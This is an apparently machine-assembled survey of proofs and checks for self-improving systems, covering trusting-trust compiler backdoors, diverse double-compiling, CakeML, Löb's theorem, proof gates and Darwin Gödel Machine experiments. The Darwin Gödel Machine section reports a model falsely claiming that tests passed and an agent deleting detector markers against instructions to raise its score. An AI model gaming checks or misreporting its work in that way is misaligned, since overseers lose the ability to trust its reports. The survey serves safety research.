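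A developer can rely on checking outputs only if someone can define a correct output. For a compiler, a few hundred lines of definitions are enough. If a user asks a language model whether to accept a job offer, or what a medical scan suggests, no checker can confirm the answer in the same way. When the developer retrains that model, evidence about the change has to come from examining the model or testing its answers.

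## Compilers that compile themselves

Developers often write a compiler in the language it translates, such as a C compiler in C. Another compiler has to compile the first version, but after that each version can compile the next. Engineers call this bootstrapping. A fault in a compiled program usually stays in that program, but when the program is a new version of the compiler, the fault can pass to every later version.

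Bootstrapping also provides a simple test. Write c(s, m) for the program that compiler m produces from source s. Starting from any existing compiler m, engineers compile the new compiler's source s three times:

`m0 = c(s, m)`, then `m1 = c(s, m0)`, then `m2 = c(s, m1)`

Different compilers produced m0 and m1, so their instructions may differ. But both should behave as s prescribes, so when each compiles s, m0's output (m1) should be identical to m1's output (m2). Any difference reveals an error. GCC's developers use this test. Passing it is weaker evidence, because it covers only the language features that the compiler's own source uses. It also can't detect a fault that m was designed to pass on.

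### Thompson's hidden change

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how a compiled compiler can contain information that its source code lacks. In C, `\n` stands for the character that starts a new line. The compiler's source in effect defines `\n` as `\n`. This circular definition works because the compiler that translates it already contains the character's numeric code.

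To add `\v`, which stands for a vertical tab, a programmer first writes the character's number, 11, into the source and compiles it, because the existing compiler would reject the same circular definition. The new compiler accepts `\v`, so the programmer can then replace the 11 with `\v`. Each compiler now builds the number into the next, although it no longer appears in the source. Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

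A malicious change can spread in the same way. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. One makes the compiled login program accept an extra password. The other acts when the compiler compiles its own source, and puts both additions into the new compiler. The attacker can then delete them from the source. Every source file looks clean, but recompiling the compiler with itself doesn't remove the additions.

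Wheeler (2009) notes in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Karger and Schell had described the possibility of this attack in 1974, and that Thompson successfully tried it on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. *Trusting Trust*, a page of personal notes, gives a different account, in which someone noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. The notes are a weaker source, but Thompson carried out the attack in both accounts.

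### Checking a compiler with a second compiler

Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, tests whether a compiled compiler matches its source. Suppose the compiler under test is A, and its developers state that an earlier compiler, P, produced it. The tester needs the source of both and an independent compiler, T. The test has three steps:

1. Compile P's source with T, which gives a substitute for P.
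2. Compile A's source with this substitute.
3. Compare the result with A, bit by bit.

The substitute and P will probably contain different instructions, because different compilers produced them. But if both are correct translations of P's source, they behave the same, so they produce identical output from A's source. If A contains code that its source lacks, the comparison shows a mismatch, unless T introduced the same code. In many cases P and A have the same source, which simplifies the test.

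Wheeler used an automatic theorem prover to show that, under certain assumptions, a match means A corresponds to its source. T and the other tools must not contain hidden code that affects this test, though T may be slow or have other faults. T must also give P's source the meaning P's developers intended, including any non-standard language features. The compiler that P's source describes must always produce the same output from the same input, or the final comparison could fail even if nobody has tampered with A.

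The second compiler, T, helps only if it doesn't share the fault. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs that different people wrote to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler argues that this matters less here, because an elaborate change that copies itself is very unlikely to arise twice by accident. An attacker could corrupt T, but would have to know which compiler the tester would use. The tester can also repeat the test with several compilers. Using T for everything would be less safe, because an attacker would then need to corrupt only T.

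Wheeler tried diverse double-compiling on three kinds of compiler. One test used two small Lisp compilers, one clean and the other with a hidden change like Thompson's. The malicious compiler could still pass the bootstrap test, but diverse double-compiling exposed it, and the differing code clearly referred to a login program.

The other two trials showed how hard it is to repeat a build exactly. TinyCC, a small C compiler, failed at first for two harmless reasons. A bug made one version choose longer instructions than necessary, and the compiler stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the last two. With GCC, the compiled program contained the name of the build directory, so Wheeler had to use the same name. GCC's build process also failed to recompile one of its libraries, although its documentation said it would. After Wheeler corrected these problems, both compilers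 matched exactly.

A match covers only one version. An attacker could add malicious code to the source of version 2 and remove it from the source of version 3. If version 2 compiled version 3, the malicious code could survive in the compiled version 3. Someone who examined only versions 1 and 3 would find nothing wrong in their source. Wheeler therefore recommends testing every version before anyone uses it as a compiler.

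### Is there a counterpart for trained weights?

Thompson's attack has a plausible counterpart in AI. Developers use existing models to write or grade training examples for new ones, so an unwanted tendency could pass from one model to the next even if nobody wrote it into an instruction. The tendency would be passed on less exactly than in Thompson's attack, because training doesn't copy a chosen piece of code into the new model.

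Diverse double-compiling is harder to apply to AI models. The closest thing to a model's source code is the training program, its data and settings, and the random numbers it used. A tester could repeat the training with independently built software and compare the weights. Rounding would usually make the weights differ unless both sets of software did every calculation in the same order. The tester would also have to pay for a second full training run. An approximate comparison would be easier to pass, but Wheeler warns that it can be extremely difficult to show that the remaining differences are harmless when an attacker may have chosen them.

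Even an exact match would establish less for a model than for a compiler. It would show that the weights came from the stated data and program, so the comparison could expose somebody who had secretly replaced the weights or added data. But a programmer can learn what a compiler does by reading its source, while nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour by reading its training data. A harmful tendency that came from the stated data would appear in both sets of weights, and the comparison would not detect it.

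### How CakeML compiled itself inside a proof

Proving a compiler's algorithm correct doesn't fully answer Thompson, because someone still has to compile the compiler. CompCert relies on an unproved OCaml compiler to do this. *Self-compilation and self-verification* (Kumar, 2016) describes how the developers of CakeML removed this dependence. CakeML is a programming language based on a large part of Standard ML, and its compiler has a correctness proof in the proof assistant HOL4. In *Verified compilation of a purely functional language to a realistic machine semantics*, Kanabar (2024) counted CompCert and CakeML as the only two general-purpose compilers with end-to-end proofs.

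The method combines three theorems. Write `compile` for the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4, `text` for the same compiler as a CakeML program, and `code` for one particular list of low-level instructions:

- **Correctness:** for every program p, `compile(p)` behaves as p does.
- **Certificate:** the program `text` computes the function `compile`.
- **Bootstrapping:** `compile(text) = code`.

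The correctness theorem covers every program, including `text`, so `compile(text)` behaves as `text` does. By the bootstrapping theorem, `compile(text)` is `code`, and by the certificate theorem, `text` computes `compile`. Therefore `code` also computes `compile`, and the proof now covers the low-level program that will run.

The developers proved the correctness theorem themselves, and their tools produced the other two automatically. To obtain the bootstrapping theorem, HOL4 evaluates `compile(text)` without using an existing compiler. It repeatedly applies the function's definition, as a person might simplify an algebraic expression, and proves each step.

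In the 2016 version, `code` consisted of instructions for an imaginary machine, and a simpler verified translator turned these into x86-64 instructions. The final theorem covers an interactive program that reads a piece of CakeML, compiles it, runs it and prints the result. If the machine starts in the right state, the program either eventually runs out of memory or behaves as CakeML's semantics requires.

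An attacker who wanted to repeat Thompson's trick would have to corrupt HOL4 itself, or the step that copies the finished instructions out of the theorem. Kumar's answer is to have other proof checkers confirm the proofs, though the proofs were too large to export easily. The trusted base also includes the model of the processor, the operating system and a C program of about 30 lines that loads the machine code. In practice, the developers still relied on an ordinary, unverified C compiler, but only to translate this small program.

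*The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2018) describes a newer design of the compiler with a series of intermediate languages, and CakeML's project page offers downloads of compilers bootstrapped in this way. In *Cakes That Bake Cakes*, Sewell, Myreen and colleagues extended the language so that a running program can compile and execute new CakeML code. One practical limit is that the compiler needs the whole text of a program at once. *Separate Compilation for a Verified Compiler* (Norrish, 2026) proposes research on compiling the pieces separately.

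### A self-improving compiler as a test case

*Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* (2026) proposes building on this work to study AI systems that design their own successors. The challenge is to build a compiler that can compile itself, uses large-scale parallel computing to search for better code, and has a proof of correctness. The proof should also cover any other properties that turn out to matter, such as keeping secrets.

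The essay's author, who also works on the verified compiler project Fiat Cryptography, gives two reasons for choosing compilers. Compilers have an unusually clear standard of correctness, and better ones would let AI companies do the same work with fewer machines. Existing verified compilers do relatively little searching and make little use of parallel computing, so the challenge would require new research.

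The safety argument is an induction over generations of the compiler. Let s be the compiler's source, and suppose we have a proof that every program refining s translates correctly. Call the first compiled version C₀, and let each version compile s to produce the next, so that Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ(s).

- C₀ refines s. A proof like CakeML's can establish this.
- If Cₙ refines s, it translates correctly. Its translation of s is Cₙ₊₁, so Cₙ₊₁ refines s too.

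Every generation therefore translates correctly. Small errors can't build up over generations, as they could if each version only approximately agreed with the last.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that the compiler keeps improving. If s allows exactly one output for each input, C₀ and C₁ give the same result when they compile s, so C₂ is identical to C₁ and nothing changes after the first round. The bootstrap test relies on the same reasoning.

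Further improvement requires either a new source or a source that leaves some choices open. A new source needs a new proof, and if the system writes that proof itself, Löb's theorem limits what it can prove about a successor's reasoning. A source with open choices might have the compiler search for ten minutes and return the fastest correct translation it finds. A faster compiler could examine more candidates and produce a better successor. But the compiler's correctness theorem would also hold for a slower successor, so developers would have to measure each generation's speed.

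The induction preserves only what the specification covers. It rules out Thompson's extra password, because the compiled login program would accept a password that its source rejects. A compiler could still leak secrets while producing correct translations, and the essay uses an email server to explain two ways this can happen.

Suppose an employee asks the server for a list of messages, and the specification allows any order. The server can be faster if it returns messages in the order it stores them, but it can also choose an order that depends on the boss's private inbox. Ten different messages have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so one correct reply could carry almost 22 bits of secret information. A compiler that serves many users could leak their source code in a similar way, by choosing between equally correct translations.

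Fixing the order doesn't solve the whole problem, because the server might take longer to reply when the boss's inbox contains certain messages. This is a side channel, a way for information to escape other than through the intended output. Even if every reply takes the same total time, the server may write to memory at different moments depending on the secret. Someone running another program on the same cloud machine might detect the difference.

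The proposed remedy is to write a menu of acceptable deterministic behaviours and let the system choose one. For the email server, the menu might contain sorting by date, by sender and by subject. The difference from the original specification lies in when the server makes its choice:

- **Original specification:** for every request, the server may choose any order.
- **Menu:** the server chooses one sorting rule, then applies it to every request.

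Each rule uses only the employee's own messages, so later replies can't depend on the boss's inbox. In the essay's words, the system "gets to surprise us exactly once". If a secret influenced the initial choice among three rules, the choice could reveal at most about 1.6 bits in total, compared with almost 22 bits for each ten-message reply under the original specification. The menu also has to cover timing and memory use to deal with side channels. The author has used a similar approach to prove that compilers don't introduce timing leaks. In those proofs, each run of the compiler settles on one deterministic behaviour, which can depend only on information that isn't secret.

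In a self-improving system, however, each generation might get to choose again, so a secret could leak a little at a time over many generations. To prevent this, developers would have to keep the first choice for all later generations or prove that no choice depends on a secret.

Writing the menu is also much harder outside software. The essay describes a menu of behaviours that all respect human rights but lead to different designs for future factories. Nobody has defined respecting human rights as exactly as an engineer can define sorting by date. The author presents the menu as a possible design principle and says the essay's main purpose is to identify a problem worth researching.

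## Can a system prove that its successor reasons soundly?

A new version of a compiler only has to translate correctly, and its developers can define a correct translation in advance. An AI system that builds its own successor may face a harder task, because the successor might use proofs to decide what to do. Suppose the successor deletes a file only after proving that nobody needs it. To show that the successor is safe, the current system must prove that whatever the successor proves about files is true. This is a statement about proof, and a 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb limits which statements of this kind a system can prove.

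### Löb's theorem and the obstacle it creates

Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write □φ for the statement "T proves φ". One might want T to prove `□φ → φ`, "if T proves φ, then φ is true", for every statement φ. Löb's theorem shows why it can't:

*If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.*

T can therefore prove `□φ → φ` only if it can prove φ. If it proved `□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1`, it would also prove 0 = 1.

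The derivation uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability. Gödel's methods make it possible to construct L so that T proves `L ↔ (□L → φ)`. The derivation also relies on T being able to prove that proofs combine (if T proves "φ implies ψ" and proves φ, it proves ψ) and to confirm any proof it has found. T can then reason as follows:

1. `L → (□L → φ)`, by the definition of L.
2. `□L → □(□L → φ)`, because T proves step 1 and proofs combine.
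3. `□L → (□□L → □φ)`, because proofs combine.
4. `□L → □□L`, because T can confirm its own proofs.
5. `□L → □φ`, from steps 3 and 4.
6. `□L → φ`, from step 5 and the assumption `□φ → φ`.
7. `L`, because step 6 is what L states.
8. `□L`, because T has now proved L.
9. `φ`, from steps 6 and 8.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies Löb's theorem to self-modifying AI. Suppose a system and its successor both use the formal theory T, and the successor takes an action a only after proving Safe(a), which means that a does no harm. The first system can examine the successor's code and prove that if the successor takes a, then T proves Safe(a), written `□Safe(a)`. To conclude that a is safe, it also needs `□Safe(a) → Safe(a)`. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only for actions that T can prove safe directly.

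Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a system to be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what it will do, a requirement they called the Vingean principle. If the first system tried to prove each possible action safe in advance, it would have to do the successor's reasoning itself.

A stronger formal system can justify trusting a weaker one. Let T₁ be T with `□φ → φ` added as an axiom for every φ, let T₂ be T₁ with the same axioms added for proofs in T₁, and so on. A system that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and the chain ends after ten generations.

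Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the chain indefinitely, both with odd side effects. The first uses an endless series of formal systems. Each system accepts the next one's proofs under a condition that it can't prove will always hold. In their example, these systems also prove that standard set theory contains a contradiction. The second adds a number k, whose value is unspecified within the system, and lowers it by one each time the system relies on a successor's proof. Since k can be as large as necessary, it never has to run out, but it is unclear what k would represent in a real agent.

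### A logic inside itself

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar built working software for a related idea, a reflection principle for higher-order logic (HOL), which is the rule "if φ is provable, then φ". They used HOL4, the proof assistant also used for CakeML, a verified compiler that Kumar had helped to build.

The method needs two copies of the logic. Outer HOL is the logic that HOL4 uses, and inner HOL is a formal description of that logic written in outer HOL. Kumar and others had already proved that every statement provable in inner HOL is true in all models of inner HOL, the mathematical structures in which its axioms hold. Fallenstein and Kumar built a particular model and wrote a program that proves that a given statement means the same in this model as in outer HOL.

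For example, if inner HOL proves that no number t satisfies t + 1 = 0, then that statement is true in the model. It means the same in outer HOL, so it is true there too.

Löb's theorem still applies, so outer HOL needs an assumption that inner HOL lacks. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. A set of this size is large enough for them to build the model.

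One such assumption justifies only one round of reflection, because inner HOL can't use it. Fallenstein and Kumar's solution for repeated replacement is called model polymorphism. They illustrate it with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Write:

- `Safe t v` for "version v, and any versions it permits, behave safely for t updates";
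- `LCA t` for "there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last".

The operating system installs version v only if it comes with a proof in inner HOL that `LCA t → Safe t v` for every t. The reflection principle then gives, in outer HOL, `LCA (t+1) → Safe t v` for every t. Outer HOL needs one more cardinal than inner HOL, but there is also one less update to cover. To show that the first version is safe for three updates, for example, it is enough to show that every version it accepts is safe for two:

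| Version | Updates still to cover | Inaccessible cardinals assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 3 |
| First update | 2 | 2 |
| Second update | 1 | 1 |
| Third update | 0 | 0 |

Every version has to meet the same requirement for every t at once, so later versions don't have to use a weaker logic. A guarantee for any number of updates requires any number of these cardinals. The existence of a Mahlo cardinal, an even larger kind of infinity, would be enough.

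The guarantee therefore depends on assumptions that nobody can prove from the usual axioms of mathematics. Fallenstein and Kumar built the tools for this kind of reasoning, but left applying them to an actual self-modifying system for later. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Fallenstein worked, explains that writing the software revealed difficulties that the earlier theory hadn't. The planned next step was to build simple models of agents that reason this way.

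### Keeping one proof system for ever

In a comment under the 2026 proposal for a self-improving verified compiler, the proposal's author suggested a simpler answer, in which developers choose one proof system at the start and never change it. Every new version would have to come with a proof in that system, or at least a proof that such a proof exists. Nobody would then have to develop a new proof system or show that it is consistent.

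This works if each proof covers only a limited claim. Fallenstein and Kumar describe the same arrangement for their operating system. Each update needs a proof that it behaves safely until the next update, and a simple code comparison confirms that the update hasn't altered the update mechanism or the proof checker. If the first version is safe and the proof system proves nothing false, every later version is safe too, without any version having to prove that the proof system is sound.

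People who rely on the system still have to assume that the checker is sound. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that a full verification needs one reflection step, from "the checker accepted this proof" to "its conclusion is true". But the checker never changes, so developers have to justify this step only once. Users of CompCert already make a similar assumption about Rocq.

The Löbian obstacle returns if the proof must show not only that the new version is safe but also that every version it later accepts will be safe. Such a proof would need the rule "whatever this proof system proves is true" inside that same system. Accepting a proof that a proof exists raises a similar problem. The proof system can't generally infer φ from "a proof of φ exists", so developers have to build that step into the checker and justify it from outside the system.

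The main drawback is that the proof system can't become stronger. A successor can still find proofs faster, because the checker checks only the finished proof. The checker could also become faster under a rule like that of Milawa, a theorem prover that Fallenstein and Kumar discuss. Milawa can replace its whole proof checker if given a proof that the new checker accepts only statements the old one could also prove. But the update mechanism can never rely on a stronger axiom, so it must reject any successor whose safety depends on one.

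This may matter little for ordinary software, since the proofs about compilers and libraries described earlier all fit into existing proof assistants. A system that does new mathematics could also explore stronger axioms, as long as the update mechanism doesn't rely on them. A more practical problem is that a permanent checker keeps its bugs, whereas developers can fix the bugs they find in Rocq. If no version of an AI system may alter its checker, people need a way to repair it that the system can't use.

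### A gate for changes to an interpreter

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes self-modifying systems in which the rules for accepting changes can change but the proof checker stays the same. The design has three parts: the substrate, which is the system that changes; the proposer, which suggests a change and supplies evidence for it; and the gate, which examines the evidence and accepts or refuses the change. The proposer can be a person, a language model or a search program and, like a compiler that produces certificates, need not be trustworthy.

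In Amin's example, the substrate is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each interpreter runs the one below it, and a program can propose a change to the interpreter that runs it. The language puts the operation first, so `(+ 1 2)` gives 3, but `(2 3 4)` normally has no meaning because 2 is not an operation.

One proposal makes a number in first place multiply the numbers after it, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24. The gate requires a Lean proof that the change is a conservative extension, so programs that already had a meaning must keep it. Since `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3, such a proof is possible, and the gate accepts the change. Another proposal would double every numerical result, so `(+ 1 2)` would give 6. No valid proof exists for this change, and the gate rejects the change before it takes effect.

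Like refinement in a compiler, the rule preserves behaviour that is already defined, so it works for adding new behaviour but not for fixing errors. If the interpreter added numbers incorrectly, the gate would reject a correction because the correction would change existing results.

Somebody would first have to change the gate's rule. Amin's tower allows this because each gate's rule is stored one level up, where a program can propose a new rule through that level's gate. Lean's kernel checks the proofs at every level, so the tower still relies on one fixed proof system. Amin's short paper lists the theory of repeated reflection among the open questions.

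### Agents that reason with probabilities

Löb's theorem is about proof, and Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that it doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggested another way round the obstacle. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study agents that choose the action with the best expected result, and ask whether such an agent would want to modify its later self. If it wouldn't, they say its properties "tile", or repeat over time like tiles across a floor.

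Their agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it is in. One version chooses a response to every possible situation at once. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. If results depend only on outward behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never has a reason to prefer the plan with self-modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent settles everything in one calculation and never has to rely on its own later reasoning.

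In the more realistic version, the agent makes one decision at a time and knows only that later decisions will follow the same rule. It can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press either a green or a red button on two occasions, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it does better to press red, even though pressing green both times would pay more.

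The theorem for this version has to assume that such failures don't happen, that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation, and that the agent can judge the value of its best future action as accurately as if it already knew the action. Demski and his co-authors compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. A working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens that assumption and shows that an error in the estimate adds the same amount to the final result. The incentive for self-modification would disappear completely only if the error shrank to zero as the agent learned.

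These are preliminary results about idealised agents. Even a complete theorem would show only that an agent has no incentive to change itself, and such an agent would keep a harmful goal as reliably as a good one.

### Proof of benefit or benchmark scores

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that it may even rewrite the part that searches for proofs.

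*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) states that before the machine makes a change, it must prove that making it now has higher utility than continuing to search for a better one. Any change that meets this condition is the best available choice, given the machine's axioms and its definition of utility.

Proofs that a change to an AI system is beneficial are much harder to find than proofs of semantic preservation. A compiler proof compares two programs, but the benefit of a change depends on the tasks the system will face. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a testing tool that might help a coding agent based on one language model but confuse an agent based on another. They therefore replaced proof with tests.

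Their system starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few children. The agent reads the logs of its own test results, suggests a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent and keeps it if it can still edit code. This process changes only the program around the language model, such as its tools and working steps, and not the model's weights.

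After 80 rounds, the best agent could edit individual parts of a file, make several attempts at a task and choose between them. The researchers tested it on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages:

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used during the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
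| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with a newer language model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The last two rows are good evidence of a real improvement, because the gains carried over to another model and another set of tasks. Selection also inflated the Polyglot score. The best agent gained 24 percentage points on the tasks used to select it, but only 16.5 on the full set.

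Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent temporarily lowered the score. A rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected both changes, and the search might never have produced that agent.

Zhang and colleagues also found a case in which an agent gamed the measure. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had passed, although it had run nothing. The researchers set the system to reduce these false reports. The agent's code added special markers to the record whenever it used a tool, so if the markers appeared in the model's own text, the detector could tell that the model had invented the tool use.

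One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly solving the problem. Another scored the full 2 after only two changes. It removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find, but the false reports continued. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

A stricter statistical test would not have prevented this. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, accept a change only if there is enough evidence that it improves a chosen measure, and they limit the chance of ever accepting one that doesn't. If the overall limit is 5%, for example, the first decision could have an error limit of 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. But removing the markers really did raise the measured score, because the measure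 itself was faulty.

Several follow-up papers appeared in 2026. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues question the assumption that a high-scoring agent will also produce good successors, and they judge an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports their theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, a system can only estimate that value from the descendants it has tested. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task before choosing a change.

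In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure determines what each agent should improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite this procedure too. Their system improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, similar to the original's gain. At predicting which research papers a conference would accept, its score rose from 0 to 71%. The first agent scored 0 because it gave answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. The language models, the tests and the method for choosing parents stayed fixed in these experiments, and the researchers state that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

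*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators change as well, because no fixed benchmark can grade work such as a research paper or a written proof. The search keeps its objective fixed during each stage and can change it between stages. Later scores are harder to interpret because both the agent and the standard have changed. Of these designs, it is the furthest from a compiler, whose source program stays the same throughout the check.

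### Do the impossibility theorems rule out a gate?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can guarantee the safety of a general AI system that modifies itself. The argument begins with Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

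Gumbau Mezquita applies this to the question of whether a program's next self-modification will leave its safety unchanged. No algorithm can answer that question for every program if the self-modification rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

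That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. The theorem rules out any single method that works for every program, but a particular program may still be easy to check. For example, a program might add one prime number to a table at each update and leave the rest of its code unchanged. Its behaviour would keep changing, yet a short proof could show that it never overwrites a certain file.

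A gate also restricts self-modification, because the system moves to a new version only if the gate accepts a proof that the version is safe. If the proof system is sound, this rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem's conditions don't hold. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that when developers restrict self-modification enough, the theorem "simply does not apply", but counts the restriction as a loss of generality. The disagreement is partly about how much freedom a system needs to count as general.

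By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has true statements with no proof in that system, so some safe successors may have no proof of safety. A gate that requires a proof would reject them, just as translation validators reject some correct translations.

Another of the paper's theorems shows that any checker that approves every system that behaves correctly on a limited number of inputs would approve some system that behaves wrongly on others. This is a serious problem for benchmark-based systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that checks proofs about code, because a proof can cover every input.

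The paper also argues that a supervisor has to be as general as the system it supervises, and so needs a supervisor of its own. This would be true if the supervisor had to work out for itself what the system might do, but a proof checker can be much simpler because the system has to supply the proof.

The theorems rule out a gate that accepts every safe successor, refuses every unsafe one and always gives an answer. A real gate must give up at least one of these properties, and its usefulness depends on how many good changes it refuses. If the Darwin Gödel Machine had required proof of benefit, it would probably have refused all 80 of its changes. A gate could instead require proof of a narrower property, such as that the new code never writes outside its own directory, and rely on tests to assess benefit.

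## Proofs that two neural networks behave alike

A neural network computes its output through a fixed series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, on large tables of numbers called tensors. Engineers represent this series as a computation graph, which records each operation and the results that feed into it. The graph specifies the computation exactly, so in principle engineers can use a proof to compare two versions of a network. The difficulty of the proof depends mainly on whether the weights have changed.

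### The same weights in a different program

Machine-learning compilers such as Google's XLA rewrite a computation graph much as LLVM rewrites a program. They simplify formulas, merge operations and split large tensors between processors. A mistake often makes the model's answers worse without causing a crash, as a compiler fault did to some of Claude's answers in 2025. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) reports that silent errors still get through XLA's test suite, which runs well over a million tests in a single pass. After one compiler update, a customer's evaluation scores fell by a factor of 100.

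These rewrites don't change the weights, so a validator can treat the weights as unknowns. Suppose one processor computes `x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + x₄w₄`. To save time, an engineer has two processors each compute half of the sum and then add the halves. Simple algebra shows that the result is the same for all inputs and weights. If the engineer forgets the final addition, one processor continues with only `x₁w₁ + x₂w₂`, and almost any input is a counterexample. Neither argument uses the trained values, which helps such checks work for models with hundreds of billions of weights.

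*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) compares a plan for training a model on many processors at once with the model's simpler definition for a single device. Like Alive2, it uses an SMT solver to check whether the two can ever give different results. To keep the formulas small, it divides the two computation graphs into stages and replaces large tensors with small ones of the same structure. A separate argument shows that the result also holds for the large tensors. Checking the largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion weights, took up to 47 hours.

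*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes Scalify, which is much faster. Scalify applies rewrite rules to both graphs and groups expressions it has shown to be equal. If the two final outputs are in the same group, the graphs are equivalent. Many layers of a language model have the same structure, so Scalify can reuse its result for one layer on the others. It checked the graphs for running Llama-3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion weights, in under three minutes. It may fail to verify a correct graph if its rules don't cover the rewrites involved.

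Sometimes the two versions are separately written programs. Zhan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, compare models in the Transformers library, the reference, with the same models in vLLM, which runs them faster. Their tool, Emerge, runs both programs, finds intermediate results that match, and generates a possible rule to explain each match, such as that one program may store a table of weights with its rows and columns swapped. An SMT solver proves some of the rules. Where an operation is too opaque for the solver, Emerge tests the rule on random inputs, so its verdict of "equivalent" can rest partly on tests.

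| Tool | What it compares | Known bugs caught | New findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | single-device definition and parallel training plan | 14 of 14 | 2 kinds of faulty plan |
| Scalify | single-device and parallel graphs for running a model | 17 of 19 | 5 bugs |
| Emerge | Transformers and vLLM versions of a model | 10 of 13 | 8 bugs |

The researchers chose different bugs, so the scores don't show which tool is best. The two bugs that Scalify missed were outside the graphs it examines.

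Developers can also prove a compiler's rewrite rules once, in advance. The rules have to work for tensors of any size and any number of dimensions, and a rule that is right for a list can be wrong for a grid. Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TensorRight*, give an example that compares two procedures:

- keep the first half of the entries along each dimension, then set to zero every entry whose positions are all past the first;
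- keep every second entry along each dimension, then do the same.

For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the first step of one procedure leaves 1, 2 and the first step of the other leaves 1, 3, but both procedures end with 1, 0. For a 4 × 4 grid holding the numbers 1 to 16, row by row, one procedure gives the rows (1, 2) and (5, 0), and the other gives (1, 3) and (9, 0). The results differ because only the bottom right entry is past the first position in both dimensions, so only that entry becomes 0.

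Testing every possible number of dimensions would never end. Arora and colleagues prove that for each rule there is a number of dimensions beyond which no new errors can appear, so their tool only needs to check the cases up to that number. The tool proved 115 of the 175 rules in XLA's algebraic simplifier, 108 of them in under a second each. It can't yet express rules that rearrange how a tensor is laid out in memory.

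The tool also proved a more general version of a rule about padding, which adds extra entries to a tensor. XLA's developers had restricted this rule, explaining in a code comment that "we cowardly refuse to think about it". *Axon* (2026), which describes an optimiser unrelated to Rinard's compiler of the same name, adapts TensorRight's method to check rewrites that the optimiser finds itself.

### Checking the kernels

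A proof about a graph assumes that each operation works correctly. Programs called kernels carry out the operations on a graphics processor, and language models now write many of these programs. Kernels can contain errors that don't appear in the graph.

Softmax, an operation that turns a list of scores into probabilities, shows how different two correct kernels can look. The plain version divides `e` to the power of each score by the sum of all such powers. A faster version first subtracts the largest score, M:

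`e^(xᵢ − M) / Σ e^(xⱼ − M) = e^xᵢ / Σ e^xⱼ`

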